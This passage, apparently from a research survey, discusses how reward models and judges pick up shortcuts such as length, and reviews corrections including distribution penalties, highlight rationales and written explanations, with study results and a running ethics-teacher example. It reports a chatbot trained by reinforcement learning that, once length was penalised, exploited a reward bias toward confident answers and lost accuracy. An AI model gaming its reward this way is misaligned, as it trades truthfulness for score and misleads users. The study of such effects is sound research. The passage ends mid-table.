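A developer can also penalise shortcuts during training instead of adding examples. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid counterfactual pairs because it is hard to know what a 100-word response would have been at 50 words. They group responses by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between groups, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. A similar penalty uses mutual information, which measures how much a score reveals about length. Both measures are zero when score and length are independent, but independence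 does not guarantee that lengthening a given response would leave its score unchanged. Both penalties can also remove a legitimate preference for longer responses when those really are better, so Wang and colleagues also test a version that compares lengths only within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones. The information bottleneck instead limits how much a judge can retain about a text while still predicting the labels. It needs no list of suspect features, but it will not remove a shortcut that predicts the labels well and takes little information to store. Developers cannot estimate any of these quantities very precisely from 20 or 40 labels.

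### When one bias replaces another

Most of these corrections, apart from content edits and borrowed responses, target features that somebody has named. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward model can lead a chatbot trained on it to exploit another. They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, which made responses that scored highly on a reward model more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a response, and repeated each setting four times.

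| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the chatbot more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. The chatbot's confidence predicted less well whether it was right, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not clearly change either. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to favour confident statements. Shorter answers might explain some of the lost accuracy, but they wouldn't explain the higher confidence.

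A test on a fixed set of responses may miss this entirely. In the standard theory, a trained chatbot produces each response with a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × exp(score / β),

where a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point. The result depends on the chatbot as well as on the judge. Suppose its responses vary in length and confidence according to a normal distribution, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. Removing a weight of w on length then changes the average confidence after training by

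−w × Cov(length, confidence) / β.

When w = 1 and β = 1, the chatbot's confidence rises by 0.5 if its longer responses tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.5, but doesn't change if length and confidence are unrelated. The same judge with the same correction gets the same test results in both cases, because the covariance is a property of the chatbot.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting chatbots for a single corrected judge. One improves without side effects. A second bias grows in two others, only one of which improves. The last gets worse without any new bias. No score computed on the fixed test set can distinguish the four, even if the set includes the true quality of every response.

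Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five made the trained chatbot worse in at least one setting, though two of these did so only in the team's own tests. Another 12 had reported improvements in the chatbot, but the published studies did not track a stated set of other biases. For the remaining 13, the studies did not measure whether a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model had improved.

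The proposed remedy is to test a correction on the responses it leads to. Developers would use the corrected judge to train a chatbot briefly, or to pick the best of several responses, and would repeat this with at least two chatbots from different families. They would measure the responses' accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. This would show whether any of the measured biases had grown, but it would not detect biases that nobody measured.

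### What applies to a judge that only gives scores

The teacher isn't training a chatbot. If her judge only marks answers that students have already written, nothing adapts to its scores, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply directly. She can test the judge on a fair sample of those answers and trust the result for similar ones.

Subtracting the effect of length from a finished judge's scores also does not change the judge's linear weights on other measured features. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for the texts from which the developer estimated the effect. On those texts, a preference for confident answers, for example, would remain but not grow.

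Retraining, by contrast, can make a judge rely more on one style feature when another is corrected. In the linear model from the previous section, suppose the judge has a content score and two style scores, length and confidence, each equal to the verdict plus independent noise of variance 1. Least squares gives each score a weight of 1/4. If the teacher balances length so that it is unrelated to everything else, its weight falls to zero and the other two rise to 1/3. The judge then relies more on content but also more on confidence. Complete content edits that left both style features unchanged would bring both style weights to zero, which is a reason to prefer them to corrections that deal with one style feature at a time.

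A judge that only gives scores can be overcorrected too. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts reward models' scores for length after training. Across all prompts in one benchmark, the average absolute correlation between score and length for five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models all ended up scoring shorter ones higher, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the old. The teacher compares answers to the same dilemma, so she should check for bias within each dilemma as well as across the whole pile.

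Some style features also correlate with moral content. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors had behaved badly, according to other users. Responses that sided with the author were on average 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A judge that had learned to penalise length would therefore tend to favour responses that excuse bad behaviour.

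Finally, a judge may later be used for more than scoring. If the teacher uses it to choose the best of 16 chatbot answers, she selects for whatever it rewards, and the proposed tests become relevant. The same is true if students see their marks and adjust. Once they notice that long answers no longer help, they may start to sound more certain, and last year's test set would not include such answers.

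## Does marking the evidence in a text teach a model to use it?

A label alone doesn't show which features of a text the annotator based it on. The annotator can narrow this down by marking the words that count as evidence for the label, which is called a highlight rationale. For example, when the ethics teacher approves the answer about the nurse, she could underline "she should tell the son, who has to live with the lie". Training on such marks can make a model highlight much the same words as people do, but there is less evidence that the model then bases its verdicts on those words.

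### Deleting the evidence

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, introduced the idea with a simple test. If a phrase is evidence that a review is favourable, a classifier should be less sure of the review once the phrase is gone. Their classifier gave each of 17,744 words a weight and added up the weights of the words in a review, so its score was w·x, where x records which words occur. For each marked phrase they made a copy of the review, v, without that phrase, and required

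y (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ).

Here y is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and μ is the smallest acceptable drop in confidence. The slack term ξ allows the classifier to violate the rule, with a penalty.

Because the score is a sum, w·x − w·v is the total weight of the removed words. The rule therefore has the same effect as adding each marked phrase to the training set as a separate short text with the review's label.

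One of the three researchers marked 1,800 film reviews, with an average of 8.6 phrases in each. They tested the classifier on 200 other reviews and averaged the results over nine overlapping training sets:

| Training reviews | No marks | Marks on half the reviews | Marks on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

With 1,600 reviews, adding the marks removed about a third of the errors. A classifier trained on 800 reviews, half of them marked, did slightly better than one trained on 1,600 reviews without marks. Keeping a random share of the marks on every review worked about as well as keeping all the marks on the same share of the reviews, so annotators did not have to be thorough. But the marked phrases could not replace the reviews. A classifier trained on the phrases alone did worse than one trained on the text left after deleting them.

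Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, then asked whether a person needed to do the marking. They tried three automatic methods that marked whole sentences. The first used OpinionFinder, a program that detects expressions of opinion, and the second used a list of about 8,000 words, most of them positive or negative. Both kept only sentences whose sentiment matched the review's label. The third marked a quarter of the sentences at random.

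| Source of the marks | Film reviews | Books | DVDs | Videos | Kitchen goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56% | 80.20% | 80.95% | 82.40% | 87.40% |
| A person | 91.61% | – | – | – | – |
| OpinionFinder | 91.78% | 81.65% | 82.35% | 84.00% | 88.40% |
| Word list | 91.39% | 82.75% | 82.85% | 84.55% | 87.90% |
| Random sentences | 90.00% | 82.05% | 82.10% | 84.15% | 88.00% |

On film reviews, random marks produced nearly half of the gain from human ones. Random sentences can help because a sentence from a favourable review is more likely than not to be favourable, so it works as an extra training text. Product reviews are short and consist mostly of opinions, which is probably why random marks did about as well there as the other kinds. (Classifiers trained with marks also had two more settings for the researchers to tune, which may explain a little of the gain.)

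The rest of the gain on film reviews seems to come from general knowledge of which words express approval, since a word list did almost as well as a person who had read every review. The teacher has no such list for her standard. "Son" and "tell" don't express approval, and a callous answer can use both.

Neither study tested whether the marks made a classifier rely less on shortcuts, because the test reviews came from the same collections as the training reviews. Random marks could strengthen a shortcut. If a marked sentence from an unfavourable review contains "horror", the classifier gets another example that links the word with unfavourable reviews.

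### Penalising everything else

Zaidan and colleagues' rule pushes a classifier to use the marked words, but it doesn't stop it from using the others too. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the use of irrelevant parts of the input directly. For one example, leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

−log p(correct label) + λ Σ_d A_d (∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)².

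The sum runs over the numbers x_d that make up the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. In a text, x_d would be one of the numbers that represent a word. A_d is 1 where the annotator considers the input irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, p_k is the model's probability for label k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in x_d.

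They tested this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test set it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, it scored about 96%, as well as the same network trained on digits without squares.

In a second experiment, a network could classify small coloured images equally well using a rule about the corners or a rule about the top row. With ordinary training, it always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set, made it learn the top-row rule instead. Only 50 marked images were needed when every training batch included some of them.

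When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But when they marked the corners as irrelevant and trained on few images, accuracy was lower than with no marks. The penalty had ruled out the easy rule, and the network had too few examples to learn the harder one. The teacher could have the same problem if she blocked the sentence rule with only 20 answers to teach her own rule.

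She would also have trouble setting λ. The usual method is to choose the value with the best accuracy on held-out examples, but if those examples contain the same shortcut, that value may be zero. Ross and colleagues suggest setting λ so that the two terms of the loss are about the same size.

They also found a method that doesn't require people to mark the evidence. After training one network, they treated the parts of the input it had relied on most as irrelevant and trained another. On the digits with grey squares, the second network recovered normal accuracy. But someone still has to examine the networks and decide which one relies on the right evidence.

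In these experiments the shortcut was a grey square in a corner of the image, away from the digit. Similarly, an annotator can leave the word "horror" unmarked in a film review. But plain prose can be part of the evidence itself. "She should tell the son" is the evidence for the teacher's verdict, and it is written in short, familiar words. A judge could ignore every unmarked word in the answer and still approve it for being plain.

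### Matching importance scores to the marks

Most later methods give each word an importance score and add a loss for the gap between these scores and the human marks. In one common version,

total loss = prediction loss + λ · (1/n) Σ_t |r̂_t − r_t|,

where n is the number of words, r̂_t is the model's importance score for word t and r_t is the human target. The scores may come from attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words. They may also come from multiplying the numbers that represent a word by the corresponding derivatives. Other versions square the gap or use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) uses this divergence to train a model that searches for relevant passages.

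Suppose the teacher marks most of the sentence "But she should tell the son, who has to live with the lie." To keep the sum short, the table treats phrases as single words. The four marked phrases share a total importance of 1, and the model's scores are invented:

| Phrase | Marked? | Target | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But | no | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| she | no | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
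| should tell | yes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| the son | yes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| who has to live with | yes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| the lie | yes | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Before training, the gaps add up to 1.00, so the average over six phrases is 0.167. After training, they add up to 0.20, an average of 0.033. If the judge gives the answer an 80% chance of approval both times, its prediction loss stays at −ln 0.8 = 0.223. With λ = 1, the total loss falls from 0.39 to 0.26, although the judge's verdict and confidence are unchanged.

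Joshi and colleagues ran the broadest test of this approach in ER-TEST. They trained BigBird, a small language model that can read long texts, on SST, a set of short extracts from film reviews, each with the evidence marked. They tried three sources of importance scores and six ways to measure the gap, and trained each combination from three random starting points. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for derivative-based scores with the loss shown above. The researchers chose this combination for their later experiments because it did best on held-out SST extracts, not because of its results on other sources.

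| Test | No marks | Marks on each extract | Marks from a word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 94.5 ± 0.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 92.0 ± 0.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 94.1 ± 0.9 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 95.8 ± 1.0 |
| Contrast consistency, IMDb | 73.9 ± 4.6 | 81.5 ± 1.9 | 83.5 ± 0.5 |

Accuracy barely changed on SST but rose on every other source. The largest gain, 5.7 points on long film reviews, is also the least certain. Its standard error is about 4 points because the three runs without marks differed so much. The gain in contrast consistency is somewhat more certain, at 7.6 points with a standard error of about 3.

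Joshi and colleagues also tried marking every word that appeared in two published sentiment dictionaries, and this worked as well as marking individual extracts. This agrees with Yessenalina and colleagues' result and again suggests that the model mainly learned from the marks which words express sentiment. The dictionary marks worked less well on artificial sentences that test specific skills, where only one of the six combinations tried made fewer errors than a model without marks.

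On inference, marking the evidence in the SNLI training pairs raised the model's macro F1 on MNLI from 46.2 to 52.4. On the inference contrast sets, accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 43.7% to 52.0%, but consistency, the share of sets in which the model labels the original and all its edits correctly, rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%. The teacher needs a consistent judge because her content test checks whether the verdict changes when the argument does.

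Other combinations reduced accuracy. When a separately trained component produced the importance scores, accuracy on long film reviews fell as low as 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points.

Joshi and colleagues also kept all the labels but marked only some of the extracts, chosen at random. Average accuracy on the three other sources was 90.9% with no extracts marked, 92.4% with 5% marked (roughly 350), 89.0% with 15%, 90.6% with half and 94.0% with all. Random variation between runs probably explains much of this pattern, since it is hard to see why marking 15% would be worse than marking 5%. Choosing the 5% by the model's own importance scores raised the average to 94.4%. On the artificial sentences, only marking every extract beat marking none.

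### Importance scores that don't show what the model uses

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) repeated much of this design with 15 random starting points instead of three. Most of the gains disappeared. With derivative-based scores, macro F1 on long film reviews was 91.0 without marks and 91.1 with them. Attention scores gave a higher F1, 93.1, largely because fewer runs turned out badly. On Yelp, IMDb and Amazon reviews, no version gained more than 0.7 points.

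They also checked whether the models had come to rely on the marked words. They measured the chance that a marked word gets a higher importance score than an unmarked one. Training on attention in the model's last layer raised this from 36% to 79% when they used the same attention to compute the scores. With DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers, the figure was 58% both before and after training. With another such method, it rose slightly, from 59% to 65%. The model had moved its last-layer attention onto the marked words but still drew on much the same words as before in the layers below. In the worked example, too, the loss could fall without any change in what the verdict depended on.

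Ferreira and colleagues then forced the models to keep the gap small, using scores that combine attention across all the layers. The models came to rely more on the marked words, and the DecompX figure rose to 77%. But F1 fell on every test, both on familiar texts and on texts from other sources. It dropped from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST extracts, for example, and from 91.2 to 89.2 on IMDb.

This is the most direct evidence on whether marking evidence teaches a model to use it, but it comes from one small model and one task. Sentiment may be an unfavourable task for testing this, because opinions occur throughout a review and the unmarked words are useful evidence too.

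Studies of other tasks also find that the scores change more than the verdicts. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT's attention to match human marks on posts. Its score for overlap with those marks was 0.54, against 0.13 for an ordinary BERT classifier, but its accuracy was only 69.6%, against 69.0%. The effect on bias was mixed. The trained model was worse at telling toxic from harmless posts when both mentioned a social group (an AUC of 0.71, down from 0.76), but better at telling toxic posts about such groups from harmless posts that mentioned none (0.84, up from 0.76). Reacting more to the names of groups would produce both changes. It should also make the model worse at ranking harmless posts about a group below toxic posts that mention none, but on that measure the trained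 model was very slightly better.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the attention of four small models on human marks across six datasets. Whether this helped depended on both the task and the model. It helped BERT recognise arguments on topics it had not seen in training, a task closer to the teacher's problem than film reviews are. For image classifiers, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports that tuning attention to match human attention left accuracy the same on ordinary, distorted and unfamiliar pictures. This is useful for making a model's attention look human, but there is no sign that it improved the model's verdicts.

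### Marks that leave something out

The marked words can also lack necessary evidence. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied three tasks in which a model decides whether a statement fits a text. In one example, the claim is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator didn't mark the sentence stating that Legendary belongs to the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group, so the marked words don't show why the claim is false.

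On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, a BERT model scored 68% when it read the full passage and 74% when it read only the marked sentences, so the marks were useful on the whole. But the model still got about a quarter of the questions wrong when it read only the marked sentences, and it would have answered 27% of those correctly from the full passage.

Carton and colleagues then added errors to the marks to see which kind did more harm. Removing about 40% of the marked words eliminated the advantage over the full passage, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. It is therefore safer for the teacher to mark too much than too little, and to mark whole sentences rather than single words.

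Training on the marks gave modest results. Carton and colleagues used one model to select the evidence and another to judge from the selection alone. The third column below shows the results of ordinary training on the human marks. The last column shows the best result from up to 72 variants. Among other changes, the variants penalised missed evidence more heavily and let the second model see the unselected words too.

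| Task | BERT, no marks | Ordinary training on marks | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The gain on inference was not statistically significant. The researchers tried to improve accuracy by ignoring marks that did not lead the model to the right answer, but accuracy stayed the same or fell, perhaps because fewer marks were left to learn from.

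Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency, one measure for finding poor marks, did not predict whether training on a set of marks would help. Sufficiency is the model's probability for the correct label given the full text minus its probability given only the marked words. A value near zero means the model gives the correct label about the same probability from the marked words alone as from the full text.

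Marks can even introduce a new shortcut. In the inference data, annotators followed different instructions depending on the label. A model trained on both full texts and texts cut down to the marked words reached nearly 100% accuracy on the cut-down texts. Carton and colleagues suspect that the pattern of marking revealed the label. The teacher could create the same problem by underlining single words in the answers she rejects and whole sentences in those she approves.

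Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether such two-part models could ignore a misleading sentence. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, for instance, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the text. The results for one type of model were:

| Task | No marks, original text | No marks, sentence added | Human marks, original text | Human marks, sentence added |
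|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 87.8 | 82.6 | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 65.4 | 63.6 | 68.7 | 63.7 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 77.1 | 56.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that models trained on human marks lost more accuracy than models trained without them when the misleading sentence was added. But the models trained on marks started with higher accuracy, and both groups ended at nearly the same level. The marks improved performance on ordinary texts but gave no protection against the misleading sentence.

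The sentences each model selected help to explain this. When the misleading sentence came first on the fact-checking task, the model trained on human marks selected both it and the real evidence 77% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without marks. The marks seem to have taught the model to pick sentences that look relevant, and the misleading sentence was designed to look relevant. Inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training, and teaching the model to reject them, reduced the drop on fact-checking from 8.8 points to 3.9.

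### Highlights compared with more labelled texts

The largest recent study is *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained two versions of a medical language model to identify, from pathology reports, which of 69 parts of the body a cancer had started in. Specialists had highlighted the evidence in each training report, and the researchers added each highlight to the training set as a separate short text. In earlier experiments, training attention on the highlights had worked less well.

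| Training texts | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| The same reports and 96,679 highlights | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| The same reports and 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

Additional reports helped more than highlights did. The researchers also tried adding 100 to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites, and overall performance generally fell.

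A further test shows that the models depended little on the highlighted words, which made up about 4% of a report on average. The first version still scored 88.1% and the second 90.0% when trained on reports with the highlights cut out. They scored 80.1% and 78.0% when trained on the highlights alone. The rest of a report may repeat the diagnosis in other words or contain cues that a specialist would consider irrelevant. Accuracy on more reports from the same cancer registries cannot distinguish these explanations, so the advantage of extra reports does not show that they made the models rely less on shortcuts.

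None of the text experiments in this section used a model as large as today's judges, or trained a model on only a few dozen labelled texts. A large language model can already identify words that express approval, so marking them probably helps it less.

### Can underlining capture a moral argument?

The teacher approves an answer when it weighs the interests of everyone affected. In the approved answer about the nurse, one sentence gives the father's comfort as a reason for the lie, and another takes account of the son. Underlining both sentences shows where the evidence is, but it doesn't show that approval requires both.

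This is especially a problem for Zaidan and colleagues' classifier. It adds up weights, and its rule makes each underlined phrase count towards approval separately, so "it will comfort him" would also raise the score of an answer that ignored the son. The deletion test might better suit a modern judge, which can take account of how sentences combine. The teacher could cut the sentence about the son and train the judge to score the shorter answer lower. This is a counterfactual edit by deletion. To keep the judge from using length as a shortcut, she could also cut an irrelevant sentence of similar length from the better answer.

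Marks can also be ambiguous. Zaidan and colleagues found four passages that one annotator had marked as evidence for a favourable verdict and another had partly marked as evidence for an unfavourable one. One passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Moral arguments also often concede a point before overriding it. If the teacher underlines "the lie would comfort him" in an answer that goes on to reject the lie, the underlining doesn't show the judge whether she approved of the concession or of the reply to it.

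The hardest case is a rejected answer that leaves somebody out. Suppose a student writes only "She may say his son is on the way, because it will comfort him." The teacher rejects this because it never considers the son's interests, but it contains no words she can underline to show that. If she underlines the whole sentence, the judge may learn that comforting a dying man is a bad reason, which is not her view. If she underlines nothing, the judge learns no more than it would from the label alone. Eilertsen and colleagues dealt with a similar gap by training attention only on posts labelled offensive or hateful. The teacher could likewise underline only the answers she approves, but those marks would not directly help the judge detect the omissions she cares about most. She could instead write an explanation saying that the answer ignores the son's interests.

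## Do written explanations help a judge learn from a few examples?

When a student's answer leaves out the dying man's son, the ethics teacher can't underline the omission, but she can write, "It never asks what the lie would do to his son." In several experiments, models trained on explanations like this relied less on shortcuts, mostly when the model was large and the shortcut was strong. But a judge can also learn to write a good reason for a verdict that depends on style.

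### What an explanation adds to a label

A yes/no label carries at most one bit of information, so 20 labels can identify one standard among at most 2²⁰, or about a million. A single sentence naming the standard could also identify it, if the judge understands the sentence. Repeating that sentence under the other 19 answers would add nothing, so their explanations are useful only if they show how the standard applies to each particular answer.

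The teacher can give the judge explanations to read alongside a new answer. She can train the judge to write an explanation as well as a verdict. Or she can put explanations in a prompt, so that each example has an answer, an explanation and a verdict, and the judge continues the pattern.

Explanations are hard to use as extra input because a new answer doesn't have one yet, and an explanation of it would give away the verdict. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, therefore gave a model the explanations of earlier examples. They built an artificial task in which the model decides, for instance, whether a row of 20 numbers contains more 80s than 40s. A code at the start of the row determines which numbers to count, and the explanation gives the code's meaning. With 5,000 training rows and only ten for each code, RoBERTa got about 62% right without explanations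 and over 98% with them. Training on ten times as many rows without explanations raised this to only 87%. When there were only a few codes, and so hundreds of rows for each, RoBERTa learned the rules without explanations and did as well as it did with them.

An explanation therefore adds information to the labels when it supplies a fact or rule that the model doesn't know and can't infer from its examples. An explanation from a teacher with 20 labels and an unusual standard would do this. She also wants explanations to stop the model from relying on irrelevant features, but Hase and Bansal found that they failed to do so. They changed the training rows so that an irrelevant pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the relevant pair. Accuracy on rows where the two pairs could differ was then only about 75%, which is what a model would get by treating both pairs as equally relevant. Listing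 only the relevant pair in the explanation didn't help. RoBERTa received the explanation as just two more numbers at the end of the row, and Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would.

The number-code study concludes that explanations can help a model separate a real feature from a shortcut only if the model already knows how to interpret them, and it predicts that language models will learn this from their initial training. Current judges can certainly read an explanation such as "It never asks what the lie would do to his son", so the number-code result probably understates how much explanations can help them.

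Adding past explanations produced no statistically significant gain on any of three real datasets. One was e-SNLI, which adds a written explanation to each SNLI pair. With 5,000 training pairs, accuracy was 84.8% without explanations and 85.0% with them. Another dataset covers how the people and organisations in a sentence are related. Explanations added 0.3 points there, while doubling the labels from 5,000 to 10,000 added 1.3, but the dataset had only 169 explanations.

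### Useful and empty explanations

Here are two ways the teacher could explain each of her verdicts on the nurse's lie:

| Verdict | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | "This is a thoughtful answer that looks at the issue carefully." | "It counts the father's comfort in favour of the lie, but says she should tell the son, because he has to live with it." |
| Rejected | "The reasoning is too shallow." | "It counts the father's comfort but never asks what the lie would do to his son." |

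The two empty explanations restate the verdict, so either would fit another answer with the same verdict just as well. The useful ones would be false of most other answers, because they name the people affected and what the student wrote about each. They also show how the parts of the argument combine, which underlining can't do.

An explanation can also teach the shortcut. If she writes "It explains clearly why the son matters" under her approved answers, she praises their prose as well as their content, and a judge could reasonably infer that clear prose is part of her standard.

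### Training a judge to explain its verdicts

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested explanations as a training target by planting shortcuts in the training data. They used four tasks for which people had already written explanations, including inference and spotting offensive posts. For each task and shortcut, they chose 1,000 training examples in which the shortcut matched the label perfectly. When length was the shortcut, all 500 offensive posts were long and all 500 harmless ones were short. The 500 test examples kept their natural mix. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to give either only the label or an explanation followed by the label.

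The results for length are the most relevant to the teacher. The first two columns of figures show accuracy after training on ordinary examples, then after training on examples with the planted shortcut. The last two show the correlation between GPT-3's verdicts and length, which is 1 if length determines every verdict and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Task | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, with explanations | Correlation with length, labels only | Correlation with length, with explanations |
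|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking factual claims | 84.2 → 60.4 | 85.0 → 80.2 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Inference | 91.6 → 69.8 | 89.2 → 76.2 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Choosing the more plausible sentence | 97.0 → 91.4 | 95.6 → 89.4 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Spotting offensive posts | 79.0 → 50.4 | 75.0 → 53.4 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Explanations removed most of the damage on factual claims and less than half of it on inference. They made little difference on offensive posts, the task closest to moral judgement, and GPT-3 still did barely better than guessing.

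Other planted shortcuts, such as the tense of the first verb, were easier to correct. Averaged over all of them, explanations reduced the drop in accuracy from 15.1 to 6.0 points on factual claims, from 20.3 to 4.9 on inference, from 11.2 to 4.7 on offensive posts, and from 5.1 to 3.9 on plausibility. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also reports that models trained with reasons did best on three datasets with strong spurious correlations.

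However, when the training data contained no planted shortcut, explanations lowered GPT-3's accuracy by one to four points on three of the four tasks. Smaller models lost more accuracy than the full model and gained less. With explanations, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters lost 13.2 points when there was no planted shortcut and gained 1.8 when there was one. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, lost 1.8 points and gained 6.9.

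The strength of the shortcut mattered too. In one experiment on inference, explanations began to improve accuracy only when the correlation between shortcut and label exceeded about 0.8. Among the teacher's 20 answers, the correlation between plain prose and approval is

(8 × 7 − 2 × 3) / √(10 × 10 × 11 × 9) = 0.50.

By that standard, the teacher's shortcut is too weak for explanations to be worth the effort. But the experiment used 1,000 labels, and at a correlation of 0.5, about 250 of them are counterexamples to the shortcut. The teacher has only five counterexamples, so a shortcut of the same strength could mislead her judge more.

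Ludan and colleagues then tested whether the content of the explanations matters. They shuffled explanations among examples with the same label, so that each still suited the verdict but was unrelated to the text. On factual claims and inference, real explanations had raised accuracy by an average of 10.3 points over labels alone, compared with 2.9 for shuffled ones. The researchers suggest that writing any explanation may distract a model from the shortcut. But most of the benefit came from explanations that fitted their texts, which is a good reason to avoid generic ones.

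The teacher may not have to write all the explanations. In another test, GPT-3 was given ten human-written explanations and the correct labels, and it wrote the rest. Training on these raised accuracy by 8.3 points on factual claims and 10.1 on inference, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human-written explanations. Because her standard is so particular, she would have to check that the reasons in the generated explanations matched her own.

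### Why the order of reason and verdict matters

Call the answer x, the explanation e and the verdict y. A judge that learns to write the explanation first is trying to raise

log p(e | x) + log p(y | x, e).

During training, e is the teacher's own explanation. Once the judge has read "It never asks what the lie would do to his son", it can predict the rejection without using sentence length, so the second term does little to teach it the sentence rule. Sentence length doesn't help much with the first term either, because it doesn't show whom an answer leaves out.

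If the verdict comes first, the sum is instead

log p(y | x) + log p(e | x, y),

and the first term is exactly what the judge would learn from labels alone. The sentence rule is as useful there as it ever was. Explanations can still help, because the judge uses the same weights for both terms, but nothing ties the verdict to the reason.

This may be part of why Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) got less encouraging results in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Their models wrote the label first. They were also much smaller, with 140 to 774 million parameters, and the shortcuts were already in the data. The researchers tested the models on examples where the words most strongly correlated with a label pointed to the wrong label.

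With 1,000 inference labels, explanations raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.0 ± 0.9 points on these misleading examples and by 1.8 points on the human-edited pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' study. Shuffled explanations lowered both scores by more than two points. With tens of thousands of labels, explanations often made models rely more on shortcuts. Results on common-sense questions were mixed even with 1,000 labels. Larger models in the same family usually benefited more, as in Ludan and colleagues' study.

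Explanations helped most with the fewest labels, which is encouraging for the teacher, although 1,000 is still 50 times as many as she has. Highlights seem to add little even with a few hundred labels. In *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021) trained BERT on 100 labels per class for five tasks, and its average score was 61 without highlights and 62 with them.

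Ross and colleagues also compared kinds of explanation. For the question of where to get a dog, one kind explained why "pet store" was right, and another explained why "park", "rug" and the other options were wrong. Both were true, but with BART-large the first kind raised accuracy by 2.2 points and the second lowered it by 4.1. Shortening the second kind didn't help. The researchers suspect that these explanations contain too many words unrelated to the correct answer. The explanation "It never asks what the lie would do to his son" is different, because it gives the reason for the correct verdict. But when the teacher compares two answers, she should probably start with what the better one gets right.

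### Explanations in a prompt

The teacher could avoid training altogether and put her explained examples in a prompt. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested this with 6 to 32 examples, close to the number she has. They used an artificial task that requires linking two facts, questions about several paragraphs, and inference. The two strongest models they tried were both versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions:

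| Model and task | No explanations | Explanation, then answer | Answer, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
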